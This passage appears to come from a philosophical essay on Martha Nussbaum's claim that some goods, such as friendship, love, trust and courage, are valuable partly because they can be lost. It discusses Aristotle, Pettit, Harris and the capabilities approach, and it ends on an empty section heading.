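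Taken literally, Nussbaum's argument implies that someone who became solitary would no longer be the same person. But a sailor stranded alone on an island is still the same man, which is why his solitude is so bad for him. Nussbaum could reply that she means a *happy* solitary and that the sailor is miserable. But then she is assuming that no social being could be happy alone, which is most of what she set out to show.

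Illness and death are also part of human nature, so by the same reasoning anyone who wished never to be ill again would be wishing to be replaced. Yet Aristotle allows that people can wish even for immortality. After years of taking bribes, Ruth could sensibly wish to be honest again, although on Aristotle's account becoming corrupt changed her enough to end a friendship. Aristotle also says in the same chapter that the thinking part of a person seems, more than anything else, to be that person. If so, a woman who gave up all company but went on thinking would be as much herself as before.

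A more modest version of the argument is sound. Anna has good reason not to count a life as better for *her* if she could enjoy it only by ceasing to care about nearly everyone she now loves. The strength of this reason depends on what she already cares about, so the argument gives no reason to deny that a contented hermit is flourishing.

### Self-sufficiency, alone and in company

If flourishing must be self-sufficient, its dependence on Ruth may seem odd. Brown, in *Aristotle on the Choice of Lives*, traces the difficulty to the Greek word *autarkeia*, which combines being independent with having enough. The historian Thucydides used it both ways: his Corinthians call the island of Corcyra self-sufficient because it has kept out of alliances, while his Pericles calls Athens self-sufficient although it is the centre of an empire. Brown calls the first kind solitary and the second political.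 Aristotle explicitly sets the solitary kind aside in I.7, where he includes family, friends and fellow citizens. On the political understanding, needing Ruth does not make Anna's life less self-sufficient, but having no friends would.

So citizenship may also be part of flourishing. In the *Politics*, as Brown reads it, people fully achieve the human good only as parts of a city. A village can supply more than daily necessities, but a city also has public institutions where people work out together what is just. Being part of a city means being a citizen, not just living there. Aristotle was a resident alien in Athens, barred from owning property, and he left twice under political pressure. By this standard, he spent much of his life without something he thought a fully good life required.

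Pinches objects that Nussbaum discusses citizenship and friendship in separate sections, although Aristotle treats them as one subject. Aristotle says that lawgivers seem to care more for friendship than for justice, and he calls agreement among citizens, for example on whether to ally with Sparta, "political friendship". Pinches blames modern liberalism for the separation. He quotes Alasdair MacIntyre on the novelist E. M. Forster, who hoped that if he ever had to choose, he would have the courage to betray his country rather than his friend. MacIntyre replied that, from Aristotle's point of view, anyone who can put the choice that way has no country. Pinches also thinks the separation leaves Nussbaum with little to say about political luck. He compares her warnings to telling volunteers for Michael Dukakis, who lost the 1988 American presidential election, that they might be disappointed.

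He is right about how Aristotle arranges his material, but Aristotle also distinguishes the friendship of fellow citizens, which a person can have with many people, from close friendship, which is possible with only a few. This difference matters a good deal for the study of luck. If Ruth leaves the council, the town will elect someone else and Anna can work with the newcomer, but the newcomer will not replace Ruth as a close friend. MacIntyre's reply is also too quick, because Anna faces a choice very like Forster's when she discovers the bribes, and noticing this does not make her any less a citizen of her town.

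Pinches' other objection is more damaging. He argues that if the self-sufficiency Aristotle has in mind belongs to a community, the good life is less fragile than Nussbaum suggests. He is right about many goods. Neighbours can cook for Ruth when she is ill, and a town can support a family whose house has burned down. But people cannot guard against losing a close friend by having dozens of them, because, as Aristotle says, nobody can live with many people and divide himself up among them. Some disasters also strike a whole community, and belonging to one protects people best against misfortunes that strike a few of them at a time. The war had already killed Hector and many of Priam's other sons, and when Troy fell, the Greeks killed or enslaved the neighbours who might have comforted him.

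Nussbaum came to think that Aristotle had made friendship too safe. In her book she had already called it steadier and less violent than the erotic love Plato describes in the *Phaedrus*. According to Pinches, she argued in a 1988 lecture on Seneca's *Medea* that Aristotle leaves room for loss and grief but not for the evil that people may do out of the anger love can provoke. Pinches agrees that friendship cannot destroy itself in this way, and that the threats to it come from outside, as when a friend dies. Ruth's corruption suggests otherwise, since nothing outside the two women ended their friendship. But Anna only loses a friend, while Medea, in the legend, kills her own children to punish their father.

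### The philosopher who can think alone

In *Book 10*, the last of the *Ethics*, Aristotle seems to take much of this back. He counts it in favour of contemplation that a wise person can do it alone, and can do it better the wiser he is. Colleagues may help, but he is still the most self-sufficient of all. In the next chapter, he adds that happiness extends just as far as contemplation does.

Brown thinks Aristotle has switched to the solitary kind of self-sufficiency he had earlier ruled out. Nussbaum treats these chapters as a Platonic aside, and the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* review of *The Fragility of Goodness* suggests that she does so mainly because they conflict with her picture of an anti-Platonic Aristotle. Gasser-Wingate looks for a single meaning, noting that Aristotle claims to be agreeing with what he said before. On this view, an activity is self-sufficient to the extent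 that its success depends on the person doing it rather than on luck or other outside help. Friends still improve what people do, as a shuttle improves weaving that could be done without one. This reading makes Aristotle more consistent but is harder to reconcile with I.7, where his explanation of self-sufficiency includes other people.

Zena Hitz's *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship* (2011) argues that friends who collaborate become part of each other's activity, so this kind of friendship fits a self-contained life better than other kinds do. But Hitz finds no evidence that Aristotle thought people without human failings would need friends. The best contemplators would therefore need friends less. If it was really the books that Anna loved on Sundays, she can go on reading after Ruth has gone.

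Even so, a philosopher cannot contemplate all day, because he has a body that needs food and care. Aristotle says that human nature is not self-sufficient for contemplation, and Brown stresses that he is not recommending the life of a hermit. Contemplation may be the part of a good life that luck can least disturb, but that does not make it enough on its own. Aristotle claims in IX.9 that nobody would choose to have *every* good thing alone, and contemplation is presumably one of those goods. If the claim is true, a philosopher with unlimited time to think and nobody to talk to would still lack something, so by the test of I.7 he would not be flourishing.

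## Are some goods valuable partly because they can be lost?

Anna's friendship with Ruth made her flourishing depend on someone who might move abroad, fall ill or start taking bribes. Even if the friendship was part of a good life and not just a means to one, it does not follow that it was worth more because Anna could lose it. She might well say it was worth having despite the risk. Nussbaum often seems to disagree, but her remarks about risk support several different claims, only one of which is the fragility thesis.

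Exposure to loss may be an unwelcome side effect of a good. People like a thin glass bowl for how it looks, and a bowl that looked the same but never broke would be better. Exposure may also be a necessary condition of a good. Nobody could have a surgeon's skill in a world where bodies never went wrong. But illness is not part of what makes the skill valuable, and nobody wants people to fall ill so that surgeons can be skilful. According to the fragility thesis, exposure is part of what makes some goods valuable. Live improvisation may be an example. People who own a pianist's flawless recordings still go to hear her improvise, partly because she may lose her way and have to find it again in front of them.

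Anyone who could make the bowl unbreakable or abolish illness should do so, even though surgery would disappear with illness. But a device that corrected the pianist's wrong notes before anyone heard them would spoil the concert.

### What Nussbaum's remarks support

First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes the passage from *The Fragility of Goodness* where Nussbaum comes closest to stating the fragility thesis. The Marginalian's *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility* reprints similar remarks from her conversation with Bill Moyers. The table sorts these and other remarks of hers by what they support.

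| Nussbaum's remark | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Courage, political commitment and love of friends lead good people into danger. | Exposure is a side effect. |
| Generosity needs other people to receive it. | Other people are a necessary condition. Exposure is a side effect of needing them. |
| There is "no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage". | Exposure is a necessary condition. |
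| A good person is like a plant, whose beauty is "inseparable from its fragility". | Exposure is at least a necessary condition. |
| We cannot close off certain risks "without a loss in human value". | Exposure is a necessary condition, or the fragility thesis is true. |
| Willingness to love despite love's instability has a beauty "absent from a completely trustworthy love". | The fragility thesis, unless only the willingness matters. |
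| Part of the beauty of human excellence "just is its vulnerability". | The fragility thesis. |

The remark about danger, which Charles Pinches quotes in his First Things essay on friendship, is the easiest to accept. A doctor who goes to treat plague victims is more likely to die than one who stays at home, but she would be no worse a doctor if she had been vaccinated first.

The remark about generosity in Nussbaum's chapter on relational goods is also weaker than it may seem. It means that generosity requires other people to exist, but not that they must be at risk of disappearing.

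"Inseparable" is ambiguous. A candle's heat is inseparable from its light, but someone reading by the candle values only the light. "A loss in human value" is ambiguous too, because removing a risk would cause such a loss even if the risk were only a condition of something valuable. Only the last two remarks in the table describe exposure as part of the value itself.

Nussbaum told Moyers that the lesson of tragedy is to care about things deeply enough for tragedy to be possible, not to "romanticize struggle and suffering." Her example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander, who has to choose between saving his army and saving his daughter. On a smaller scale, a parent may find that an important meeting clashes with a child's school play. People who hold their commitments lightly can drop whichever one causes trouble, so they are never torn in this way. She is surely right that they are missing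 something, but they are missing serious commitment, and the pain of conflict is a drawback that comes with it.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the remarks suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Courage, love and social virtue are among the most valuable things in a human life.
2. Each consists partly in responding well to things that people do not control and may lose.
3. If people could not lose anything, they would have nothing to respond to in this way.
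4. So people cannot remove every risk of loss without losing these goods.
5. Part of what makes the responses valuable is that the people who make them really are exposed.
6. So exposure is part of the value of these goods, and full security would lessen it.

Lines 1 to 4 make exposure a necessary condition, and line 5 turns the argument into a defence of the fragility thesis. Knox stresses that people could become wholly immune to luck only by renouncing the goods vulnerable to it. That point supports line 4, but someone could accept it and still wish that things were otherwise.

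Health is a counterexample if the conclusion applies to every good. A cure for a disease does not make health less valuable for people who would otherwise have caught it. Nussbaum can reply that line 2 is not true of health, because health is a state of the body and not a way of responding to anything. This answers the objection about health, but medicine has also made love safer. For most of history, parents could expect at least one of their children to die. Few parents in rich countries now lose a child, and hardly anyone thinks vaccination has made parental love less valuable.

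Nussbaum's best answer is that love needs some exposure to loss, but that more exposure adds nothing. Similarly, a card game needs a chance of losing, but it does not get better as the odds get worse. This makes the fragility thesis more believable, but a much weaker reason to leave any particular danger in place, because people who no longer fear smallpox can still lose each other in many other ways.

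### Odysseus, Calypso and the gods

In "Transcending Humanity", the last essay in her collection *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum extends the argument from particular risks to death. She returns to the scene in Homer's *Odyssey* in which Odysseus has spent seven years on the island of the goddess Calypso, who offers to make him immortal and ageless if he will stay as her husband. He admits that his wife, Penelope, cannot match a goddess in looks or stature, but he still wants to go home, and says he will endure it if some god wrecks his ship on the way. Most readers want him to go, and Nussbaum takes this as evidence that they prefer a human life to a god's.

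Her explanation is that much of what people admire in one another is a response to human limits. Aristotle said in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it would be absurd to imagine the gods making contracts, returning deposits or standing firm in danger. He added that they have nobody to be generous to and no bad appetites to control. *Nussbaum* (2009), a blog post about a chapter of her book *The Therapy of Desire*, reports that she makes the same point about Achilles, whose courage no immortal god could have. *Comments on Nussbaum*, by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, summarises a related argument that compares life to a banquet, which has a structure in time and comes to a natural end. On this view, if people never died, their activities could not have the kind of value they have now.

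Odysseus's choice is doubtful evidence for this, because he never says that he prefers Penelope for being mortal. *Political Theory on Death and Dying* attributes his choice to love of his own and a desire to see and know things, and says he longs to return home even if he must eventually die as a result. On this account, death is a drawback he accepts. Nothing in his speech suggests that he would have refused if Calypso had offered to send him home and make his whole family immortal.

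The gods of Greek myth are not safe from loss either. Calypso complains bitterly when she loses Odysseus, and Zeus weeps for his mortal son Sarpedon. Prometheus cannot die, but he defies Zeus to help human beings, and an eagle tears out his liver every day as punishment. It would be strange to deny that he is brave. Nussbaum could reply that the more a god can suffer and lose, the more its virtues resemble human ones. This is a good reply, but it makes mortality less important to the argument, because courage requires having something to lose, which need not be one's life.

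Aristotle, however, used the gods' lack of courage to argue that contemplation, which the gods do have, is better than practical virtue. *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine* (Malanowski and Baima, 2022) quotes the passage in which Aristotle rejects the advice that mortals should think mortal thoughts, and urges people to become as much like the immortals as they can. Plotinus, who developed Plato's philosophy in the third century AD, went further and said that the wise will leave behind the life of the merely good citizen for the life of the gods.

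Nussbaum agrees with Aristotle that gods would have no use for courage. To conclude that people should not want to be gods, she also needs the claim that a good human life must be one that a human being could live. She defends this with the argument she used about the happy solitary, that if I wished for such a life, I would be wishing for someone else to take my place. The argument is more plausible here, since becoming a god would change a person much more than losing all their friends. But it shows at most that immortality would be no use to Odysseus, which doesn't make a god's life worse than his.

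### Leaving the human condition and excelling within it

Nussbaum rejects the wish to leave the human condition behind, but accepts the wish to excel within it. Someone who wants to be braver, or to understand a friend better, is trying to rise above how people usually live, but she is still trying to do well at something human. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) calls this an "internal" account of transcendence, one always rooted in the human context. The essay adds that, if Nussbaum is right, attempts to base ethics on theology are superfluous, because they go beyond the limits of human experience and reason.

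A similar distinction comes up in debates about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go far beyond human limits. Malanowski and Baima discuss Susan Levin's complaint that transhumanists waver between wanting to improve human capacities "while remaining within a human modality" and holding that nothing about us needs to stay the same. Other critics have asked whether enhanced beings would be better at what people do now or would do something completely different. That question is probably the most practical way to apply Nussbaum's distinction. A woman who is still quick-witted at a hundred and ten is doing better at human activities, while a being that could not be hurt and needed nothing from anyone would not be doing many of them.

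*We Can Flourish as More than Human*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, rejects the assumption that people flourish only as the kind of being they are now, "between the beasts and the gods". The disagreement is hard to settle because changes of this kind usually come in small steps. Curing an infection is plainly a way of doing better within human life. Curing cancer would be too, and perhaps slowing the decay of the heart. After enough such steps, people would have something close to what Calypso offered, without ever having chosen to stop being human. Nussbaum's distinction can be real even if the boundary is vague, as it is between childhood and adulthood, but it gives people no reason to refuse any single cure.

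### Harris on diamonds and wine

Harris (1997), in *Dignity and Vulnerability*, defends fragility in another way. He is concerned more with whether good people can break down than with whether they can lose what they love. He opposes a tradition he traces from the Stoics through Christianity to Kant, in which every failure of character is a failure of strength. One of his epigraphs is Nussbaum's line about vulnerability and the beauty of human excellence, but he omits the words "part of", so that vulnerability seems to account for all of that beauty.

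Harris compares two kinds of admiration. People who love diamonds value their hardness, and a stone that looked the same but could not cut a rhinestone would not be a diamond. If scientists made a liquid that tasted exactly like Château Margaux but could never turn to vinegar, wine lovers might enjoy drinking it, but Harris thinks they would not admire it as they admire wine, which a maker produces from materials that can spoil. He thinks we admire good character in both ways.

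By fragility he means a disposition to what he calls "integral breakdown". This is more than pain, however intense. A person who breaks down in this sense can no longer function as an agent, perhaps because of deep depression, debilitating shame or the loss of the will to live. Harris classifies breakdowns by their cause:

- A *malignant* breakdown comes from a vice. An alcoholic loves his family, keeps failing them, and is tortured by the thought that they cannot trust him.
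- A *nonvicious* breakdown comes from the lack of an exceptional virtue. A young American soldier believes in the war against the Nazis but falls apart under fire at Normandy, and other men die because of it. The breakdown does not make him a coward, since most people could not have withstood what he faced.
- A *benign* breakdown comes from something good. Grief disables a loving mother whose child has died.

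Harris's test for good fragility has two parts. An admirable trait must be able to cause the breakdown, and removing the trait must damage the person's character more than the breakdown does. The grieving mother meets both conditions, because she would have coped better if she had loved her child less, but she would then have been a worse mother all along. Harris notes that the comparison with wine fails, because a wine that has begun to turn is less good than it was, whereas the mother is as good a person as ever.

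By contrast, we can call a man courageous without supposing that some danger would be too much for him, and more courage always helps him deal with danger. Love can itself create the stress that a person has to bear, and loving more may make it worse. If nothing that happened to his children would affect a father's work or sleep, we would wonder whether he loved them.

This is compatible with Nussbaum's view, because she and Harris are talking about different things. Her plainest example of a good that needs risk is courage, which requires danger in the world but not weakness in the person. Love requires that the person can be hurt, but it doesn't obviously require danger.

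Harris's own example suggests that we can value vulnerability to loss without valuing actual danger. Wine lovers may want a wine that would spoil if they left it by a radiator, but they keep it in a cool cellar so that it doesn't. A mother who would be devastated by her son's death loves him just as much on days when he is perfectly safe. So Harris gives a good reason not to make people incapable of grief, for instance with a drug that left them calm at a funeral, but no reason to let their children come to harm.

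A defender of the fragility thesis might answer that love is an activity, and that much of what parents do is protect their children from harm. If nothing could hurt the boy, his mother would never sit up with him through a fever. That is true, but she could still read to him, teach him to swim and laugh at his jokes, and few mothers would want a child to get fevers for the sake of nursing him through them.

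Harris's test is also incomplete because it compares only damage to character, and a breakdown can ruin other things. If the grieving mother cannot get out of bed for a year, her surviving children suffer. Recovering sooner would help her family, even though it would not improve her character.

### A completely trustworthy love

Nussbaum's remark that something is missing from "a completely trustworthy love" is puzzling, because most people hope for a partner they can trust completely. Pettit's *Restating the claims* (2018) offers an explanation of this hope. The essay defends his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, which argues that love, friendship, honesty and respect share a structure. In each, one person gives another some benefit and would still give it if circumstances were different. An honest woman would tell the truth even if a lie suited her better. A lover would still care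 for you even if, like Jack in Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, you turned out to have a name he disliked.

Pettit calls such goods robust. The care has to hold only where there are still reasons of love to give it, nothing more important overrides them, and the lover can still act on them. Within that range, it must hold even in extremely unlikely situations. Pettit argues that people care about situations that will almost certainly never arise because they want a different kind of protection from each other than from nature. Lowering the probability of infection is enough protection against a virus, so people are happy to get vaccinated. But they want security against another person's whims, meaning that the other person is not even calculating whether to let them down.

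If Pettit is right, people value love and friendship partly for their resistance to change, which looks like the opposite of fragility. The best reply uses his own concessions. He accepts that falling in love may make people more vulnerable overall, because it leads them to give up "stoic self-sufficiency". A loving disposition protects them from the partner's caprice, but the relationship exposes them to many other dangers. He also accepts that the disposition may not be very stable over time. At forty, Ruth would have stood by Anna through any scandal, but by sixty she had become someone who would not. So a friendship can be both robust and fragile. This reply keeps Pettit's view from refuting the fragility thesis, but it doesn't support the thesis, because everything he describes is consistent with fragility being a side effect of these goods rather than part of their value.

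In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's book, Hurley makes an objection that is more useful to Nussbaum. He imagines that someone has permanently conditioned a stranger to favour Hurley, much as the authorities in *A Clockwork Orange* condition a violent young man until violence makes him sick. The stranger might be more reliable than any of Hurley's friends, but Hurley would not consider the stranger a friend. Robust favour is therefore not enough for friendship. Hurley suggests that friends also share care, trust and intimacy.

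The case is easiest to see in romantic love. Suppose Sofia could give her husband, Daniel, a drug that made it impossible for him to stop loving her. She would be safer, but his staying would no longer be up to him, and she might reasonably feel that she had lost the love she was trying to keep. So love seems to be worth more because the other person could withdraw it. Pettit agrees at least that people should be free to withdraw love. He thinks the law should support respect, but he calls love and friendship "discretionary" because people may drop them without punishment.

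However, Daniel can be *able* to leave without being *likely* to. If his character makes leaving unthinkable, his love is no worse than that of a man who is often tempted to leave. Love that is completely trustworthy because of the lover's character lacks nothing. Nussbaum has reason to object only if the guarantee comes from something other than the lover himself.

A simpler objection to Nussbaum's sentence is that she finds the beauty in people's *willingness* to love despite love's instability, so perhaps only the willingness matters and the risk adds nothing. Suppose two couples marry at twenty-five, all four people equally willing to stand by their spouses through anything. One husband spends ten years nursing his wife through an illness. The other couple have fifty healthy years. Nobody would tell the second couple that their good luck made their marriage worse.

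The best reply is that the lucky couple did not know they would be lucky. If they had been certain from the start that nothing could go wrong, they could only have supposed that they would face trouble if it came. This is right, so this kind of willingness requires at least believing that there is a risk. But their willingness would have been just as real if, unknown to them, nothing could have gone wrong. It is also only part of what was good in their fifty years of marriage, so a couple who knew they were safe would miss this one admirable thing but could have nearly all the rest.

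### Trust and generosity

Trust seems by definition to need exposure to loss. A shopkeeper who leaves a new assistant alone with the till trusts her, but he has less need to trust her if he films the till and counts the money every hour. Nussbaum told Moyers that ethical life is based on "a trust in the uncertain", and Polymestor's betrayal of Hecuba shows how much people can risk by trusting.

That makes exposure necessary for trust, but some trust is only a second-best substitute for safeguards. Patients have to trust surgeons partly because they cannot check the work themselves, and most would welcome more inspections. But when the shopkeeper trusts his assistant, he treats her word as good enough, and a camera would take this away even if he never watched the recordings. Trust of this kind is the best support for line 5 of Nussbaum's argument, because leaving himself open to theft is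 part of what he gives her.

Even here, the likelihood of theft adds no value. If the assistant is perfectly honest, the money is safe, but the shopkeeper has still left its safety up to her. He also doesn't have to risk everything he owns, since he can trust her with the till and still insure the shop against fire.

Generosity supports the fragility thesis much less. It needs a recipient, and the giver usually has to give something up, but neither of them has to be poor or in danger. A man can be generous with his time to a neighbour who is richer than he is. The hardest case for this view is the poor widow in the Gospels, who gives two small coins to the temple treasury while rich people give far more. Her gift is the most admirable because it was all she had to live on, so her exposure to hunger seems to be part of its worth. But her gift would be no less generous if her neighbours heard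 what she had done and fed her for the rest of the month. It is admirable because of how much she was ready to give up, and the risk of hunger is a measure of that.

### Hard-won achievement

Most climbers value climbing a mountain more than riding to the top in a cable car, although the view is the same. Suppose a climber wore a harness that corrected every mistake, so she was certain to reach the summit. She would still get tired and cold, but she could take little credit for arriving. Achievement therefore seems to be a good that guaranteed success would lessen.

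Climbing suggests, however, that an achievement can depend on the possibility of failing without depending on the possibility of dying. A rope saves a climber who falls but does not get her up the rock. A few people climb high cliffs without one and value the danger itself, but most climbers are glad of the rope and do not feel that it makes the climb less worthwhile. They would object to a guarantee of success. A protector can therefore remove the risk of death while leaving the possibility of failure in place.

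The risk that adds to an achievement's value is the risk of failing to get it, rather than of losing it. Once a climber has reached the summit, nothing can change the fact that she did, and her achievement is not worth less for being permanently safe. Achievement therefore supports the claim that some goods are worth more because people might have failed to get them, which is close to the fragility thesis but distinct from it.

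Even the chance of failing can be very small. An expert who has never fallen on a route still climbs it, and climbs it better than a beginner who barely gets up. The corrective harness spoils the climb because success no longer depends on the climber. The drug would spoil Daniel's love for a similar reason, and the camera would spoil the shopkeeper's trust. In each case the outcome has to be up to someone who could act otherwise, which leaves the other people involved exposed to some extent, though things need not go wrong often.

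### Courage where nothing threatens

Nussbaum's claim that there is no courage without risk needs a small correction, because courage requires people to believe, with some reason, that they are in danger, but the danger need not be real. If a woman carries what she takes to be a live grenade away from a crowd and it turns out to be a dummy, she was never in danger, but she was as brave as if it had been real.

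People admire a rescuer more when the river is more dangerous, but no decent rescuer wants children to fall into rivers, and a town that fenced its riverbank would not regret the rescues that no longer took place. Aristotle remarks in the *Politics* that just punishments are good only because we cannot do without them, and the same seems true of much courage. If nothing threatened anyone, courage might disappear and nobody would be worse off.

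*And All Shall Be Changed*, an essay in Christian ethics, considers this question for the life that believers expect after the resurrection, when nothing will threaten anyone. It argues that people need the virtues primarily to enjoy perfect conditions, rather than to repair a broken world. They would need courage, for example, to enjoy the full bodily presence of God. Similarly, people in ordinary life can find it hard to accept great happiness or great love without turning away. But this strength to bear something overwhelming and good is a different quality from the courage Nussbaum has in mind, which people show when they may come to harm.

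A better reply for Nussbaum is that some dangers come from good things and not from evils such as war or fire. A teacher who gives up a secure job to found a school may fail. A man who tells a friend that he loves her may learn that she does not love him. A councillor who speaks against a popular plan may lose her seat. Removing these dangers would require guaranteeing the success of every school, the answer to every declaration of love and the result of every vote, which would do the same kind of damage as the drug and the corrective harness.

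Courage would therefore still be worth having in a much safer world, because people would still need it to pursue things whose outcome depends on themselves and on each other. Courage requires danger, but its worth comes from what the teacher, the lover and the councillor are trying to do.

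## Which vulnerabilities should be reduced

People who have enough to eat find it easier to praise vulnerability. If philosophers teach that a good life has to be fragile, comfortable people may use this to excuse poverty, untreated illness and oppression. For example, a landlord who can evict his tenants at a week's notice might tell them that human excellence is beautiful partly because it is vulnerable, like a vine exposed to the weather. The tenants could reply that a secure lease would not make them any less excellent.

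Critics raised this objection against *The Fragility of Goodness*. Drapało (2021) applies it to Hecuba in *The Art of Imagining*, a study of how Nussbaum's thought developed. Drapało thinks Nussbaum overemphasized Polymestor's betrayal and overlooked how powerless Hecuba was once Agamemnon had refused to help her. If Hecuba could have taken Polymestor to court, she would have grieved for her son just as bitterly, but she might not have killed two children. Her trust in Polymestor would have been just as good if she had had a remedy when he betrayed it.

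### Misfortune and injustice

Nussbaum replied in "Transcending Humanity", which discusses Odysseus's choice of a mortal life. As Drapało quotes her, she thought it perfectly reasonable to want people "not to be hungry, not to be ill, not to be without shelter", and said that such jobs are there "for politics to do". Her list also includes betrayal and bereavement, which fit it less well. A government can end hunger without damaging anything people value about food. It could end betrayal only by making people unable to betray each other, as Sofia's drug would have done to Daniel.

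In the preface to her reissued book, Nussbaum explains that by 2001 her close reading of the Stoics and her growing work in political philosophy had given her a new perspective on some of its topics. Van Domselaar (2014), in *The fragility of rightness*, quotes her remarks there that "some human values simply open the human being to risk", such as caring about children, friends and politics, and that a just political order can overcome "much needless suffering". Nussbaum still believed that a mother who loves her son puts herself at the mercy of luck, but she wanted people to ask whether politics could prevent hardships such as his having only dirty water to drink.

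One person's luck may be the result of someone else's decision. Nussbaum points out in *Compassion & terror* that the Athenians who first watched Euripides' *Trojan Women* had recently voted to kill the men of Melos and enslave the women and children. The women of Melos, like Hecuba in the play, could not control the loss of their city, but many people in the audience had voted for it. Even in an earthquake, the number of deaths depends partly on how well people have built.

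Nussbaum used the example of earthquakes to argue against the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral philosophers were too eager to bring good news and valued Greek tragedies for showing suffering that nothing explains or makes up for. Van Domselaar reports that Nussbaum called this attitude "a recipe for social lassitude", because people who think that horrors lie outside their control will not try to prevent them. That belief may still be true, even if Nussbaum is right about its effects.

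Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, suggests a way to tell which horrors people could prevent. Anyone making a decision faces the obvious question of what to do. Sometimes they should also ask what she calls the tragic question, which is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Suppose a nurse is alone on a ward at night when one patient needs pain relief and a confused patient is trying to climb out of bed. The obvious question is whom to help first, and the tragic question is whether she can avoid failing one of them. If she cannot, the hospital should look at how it staffs the ward.

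Van Domselaar doubts that better planning can remove all such conflicts. Limits of time and technology, and human nature, may bring people's legitimate claims into conflict even in a society without stupid or malicious officials. If two patients need the only liver available tonight, one of them may die, however well the health service is run. Nussbaum is fairly cautious too, and thinks there will "usually" be some way to work towards a future in which everyone can have what they are entitled to. According to the 2001 preface, which Drapało quotes, a plurality of genuine goods "always leaves open the possibility of conflict".

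Nussbaum does not estimate how much suffering comes from injustice, and doing so would be hard because most disasters have several causes. But governments do not need that estimate, because they can ask of each kind of loss whether anyone could prevent it without damaging something more important.

### The capabilities approach

The Stoics gave Nussbaum an idea that she thought Aristotle lacked, that all human beings have equal dignity. Aristotle describes a good life in detail but reserves it for a small group of male citizens, whereas the Stoics, as Drapało notes, included women, slaves and foreigners among their students. The Stoics made dignity independent of luck because otherwise healthy, well-born people would be worth more than people who were sick and poor. This led to the problem Nussbaum found in Seneca's letter on slavery. The Nation's *Martha Nussbaum Thinks the So-Called Retreat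 of Liberalism Is an Academic Fad* describes her similar complaint that the wider cosmopolitan tradition imposes no duties of material aid.

Her solution combines the Stoics' belief in equal worth with Aristotle's belief that people need things they do not control. Bad luck cannot reduce a woman's dignity, but it can leave her in conditions unworthy of it. Her dignity then gives her a claim on other people to improve those conditions.

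The capabilities approach, which Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed in different versions, is a theory of what people can claim. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, and a functioning is actually doing or being it. A woman who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but she could choose to eat. In a paper on regulation, Nussbaum argues that governments should generally aim to give people capabilities rather than "dragoon" them into a particular way of life. Someone with access to good health care, for example, may still refuse it.

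Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to an adequate threshold in each. Because the capabilities differ in kind, having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. She remarks that everyone would protest if the Supreme Court tried to satisfy a claim to religious liberty by giving people more of some other good, such as the right to vote.

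Several of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list protect people from bad luck, including being able to live a life of normal length, to have enough food and shelter, and to be secure against assault. Other items make little sense for people who can never lose anything. The item "Emotions" includes being able to love those who care for us and "to grieve at their absence". A government that put a drug against grief in the water supply would take away a central capability, even if it prevented a great deal of pain. But the same item includes not having one's emotional development "blighted by fear and anxiety", so on Nussbaum's view a child should grow up able to mourn her parents without constantly expecting to lose them. Play also involves some exposure, since nobody can really play a match whose result has been fixed, and children sometimes fall over when they play tag.

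A state can provide Jane with a doctor, but it can only create conditions that help her make friends. It can make sure that she does not need a second job in the evenings, that the streets are safe enough for her to visit people, and that clubs, churches and unions are free to meet. Whether she makes friends then depends on her and on the people she meets. The approach is therefore a theory of both which external goods a society must supply and which ones it must leave room for.

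### Two people with the same income

Leila and Tom each earn £500 a week in the same warehouse. Leila has a permanent contract with sick pay and three months' notice. Tom works for an agency, which could end his job next week with a text message. If we compared only their incomes, we would conclude they were equally well off.

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that someone in Tom's position is already worse off. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this an improvement on the theories of Sen and Nussbaum, because it counts insecurity about future functioning as a disadvantage, as well as low functioning now. Wolff and de-Shalit hold that people need a genuine opportunity for *secure* functioning.

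Suppose the agency never ends Tom's job, and after ten years he has earned exactly as much as Leila. He has probably worried more, and he has turned down a two-year lease and a training course because he couldn't be sure of paying for them. He went to work when his back hurt and said nothing when the safety guard came off a machine. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that disadvantaged people often have to risk one functioning to protect another, even when nobody coerces them. They call a disadvantage "corrosive" if it leads to others, as Tom's insecure contract does when it damages his health.

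Berges (2006) reports in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* that one of the book's first conclusions is that disadvantage is "plural". This is one reason money does not always make up for it. An extra £50 a week would help Tom save, but it would not make him feel safe enough to complain about the machine.

Wolff and de-Shalit carried out 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. They did not try to produce statistics, so the interviews are better evidence of what can matter to people than of how many people it matters to. They also argue that Nussbaum's list should include being able to do good to others. This would bring it closer to Aristotle's view that people need resources partly so that they can act well. Tom, for example, cannot promise to help with his sister's rent, although he would have the money in most months.

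Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, accepts only part of this. Herington imagines three women who have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect but is told she is healthy because of a laboratory mix-up. Carol really is healthy. All three live outwardly identical lives for ten years and die in a car accident on their fortieth birthday. Herington argues that Ava's life went worse because she knew about the danger and presumably feared it, but that Bao's life went as well as Carol's.

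If this is right, insecurity made Tom's ten years worse only because he knew about it. A colleague who wrongly thought her agency job was permanent, and who never lost it, would have lived as well as Leila. This seems plausible when we look back on a life, but governments have to decide in advance. Herington agrees that anyone choosing beforehand has a strong reason to prefer Carol's position to Bao's. If a health service had a thousand women with Bao's heart condition, each with a 30 per cent risk of death a year, it should expect about 970 of them to die before forty. The fact that the risk does not harm the few who survive would not excuse the service for failing to reduce it.

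Herington also distinguishes believing that one is secure from feeling secure. An undocumented migrant who takes medication for anxiety may feel calm while knowing that he could lose his home. Similarly, calming Tom's nerves would not be enough, because without a more secure job he would still be right not to sign the lease. Herington sets aside risks that other people impose, since imposing a risk may wrong someone even if it never causes harm. The agency may also wrong Tom in this way if it keeps him insecure only for its own convenience.

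### When protection makes people more vulnerable

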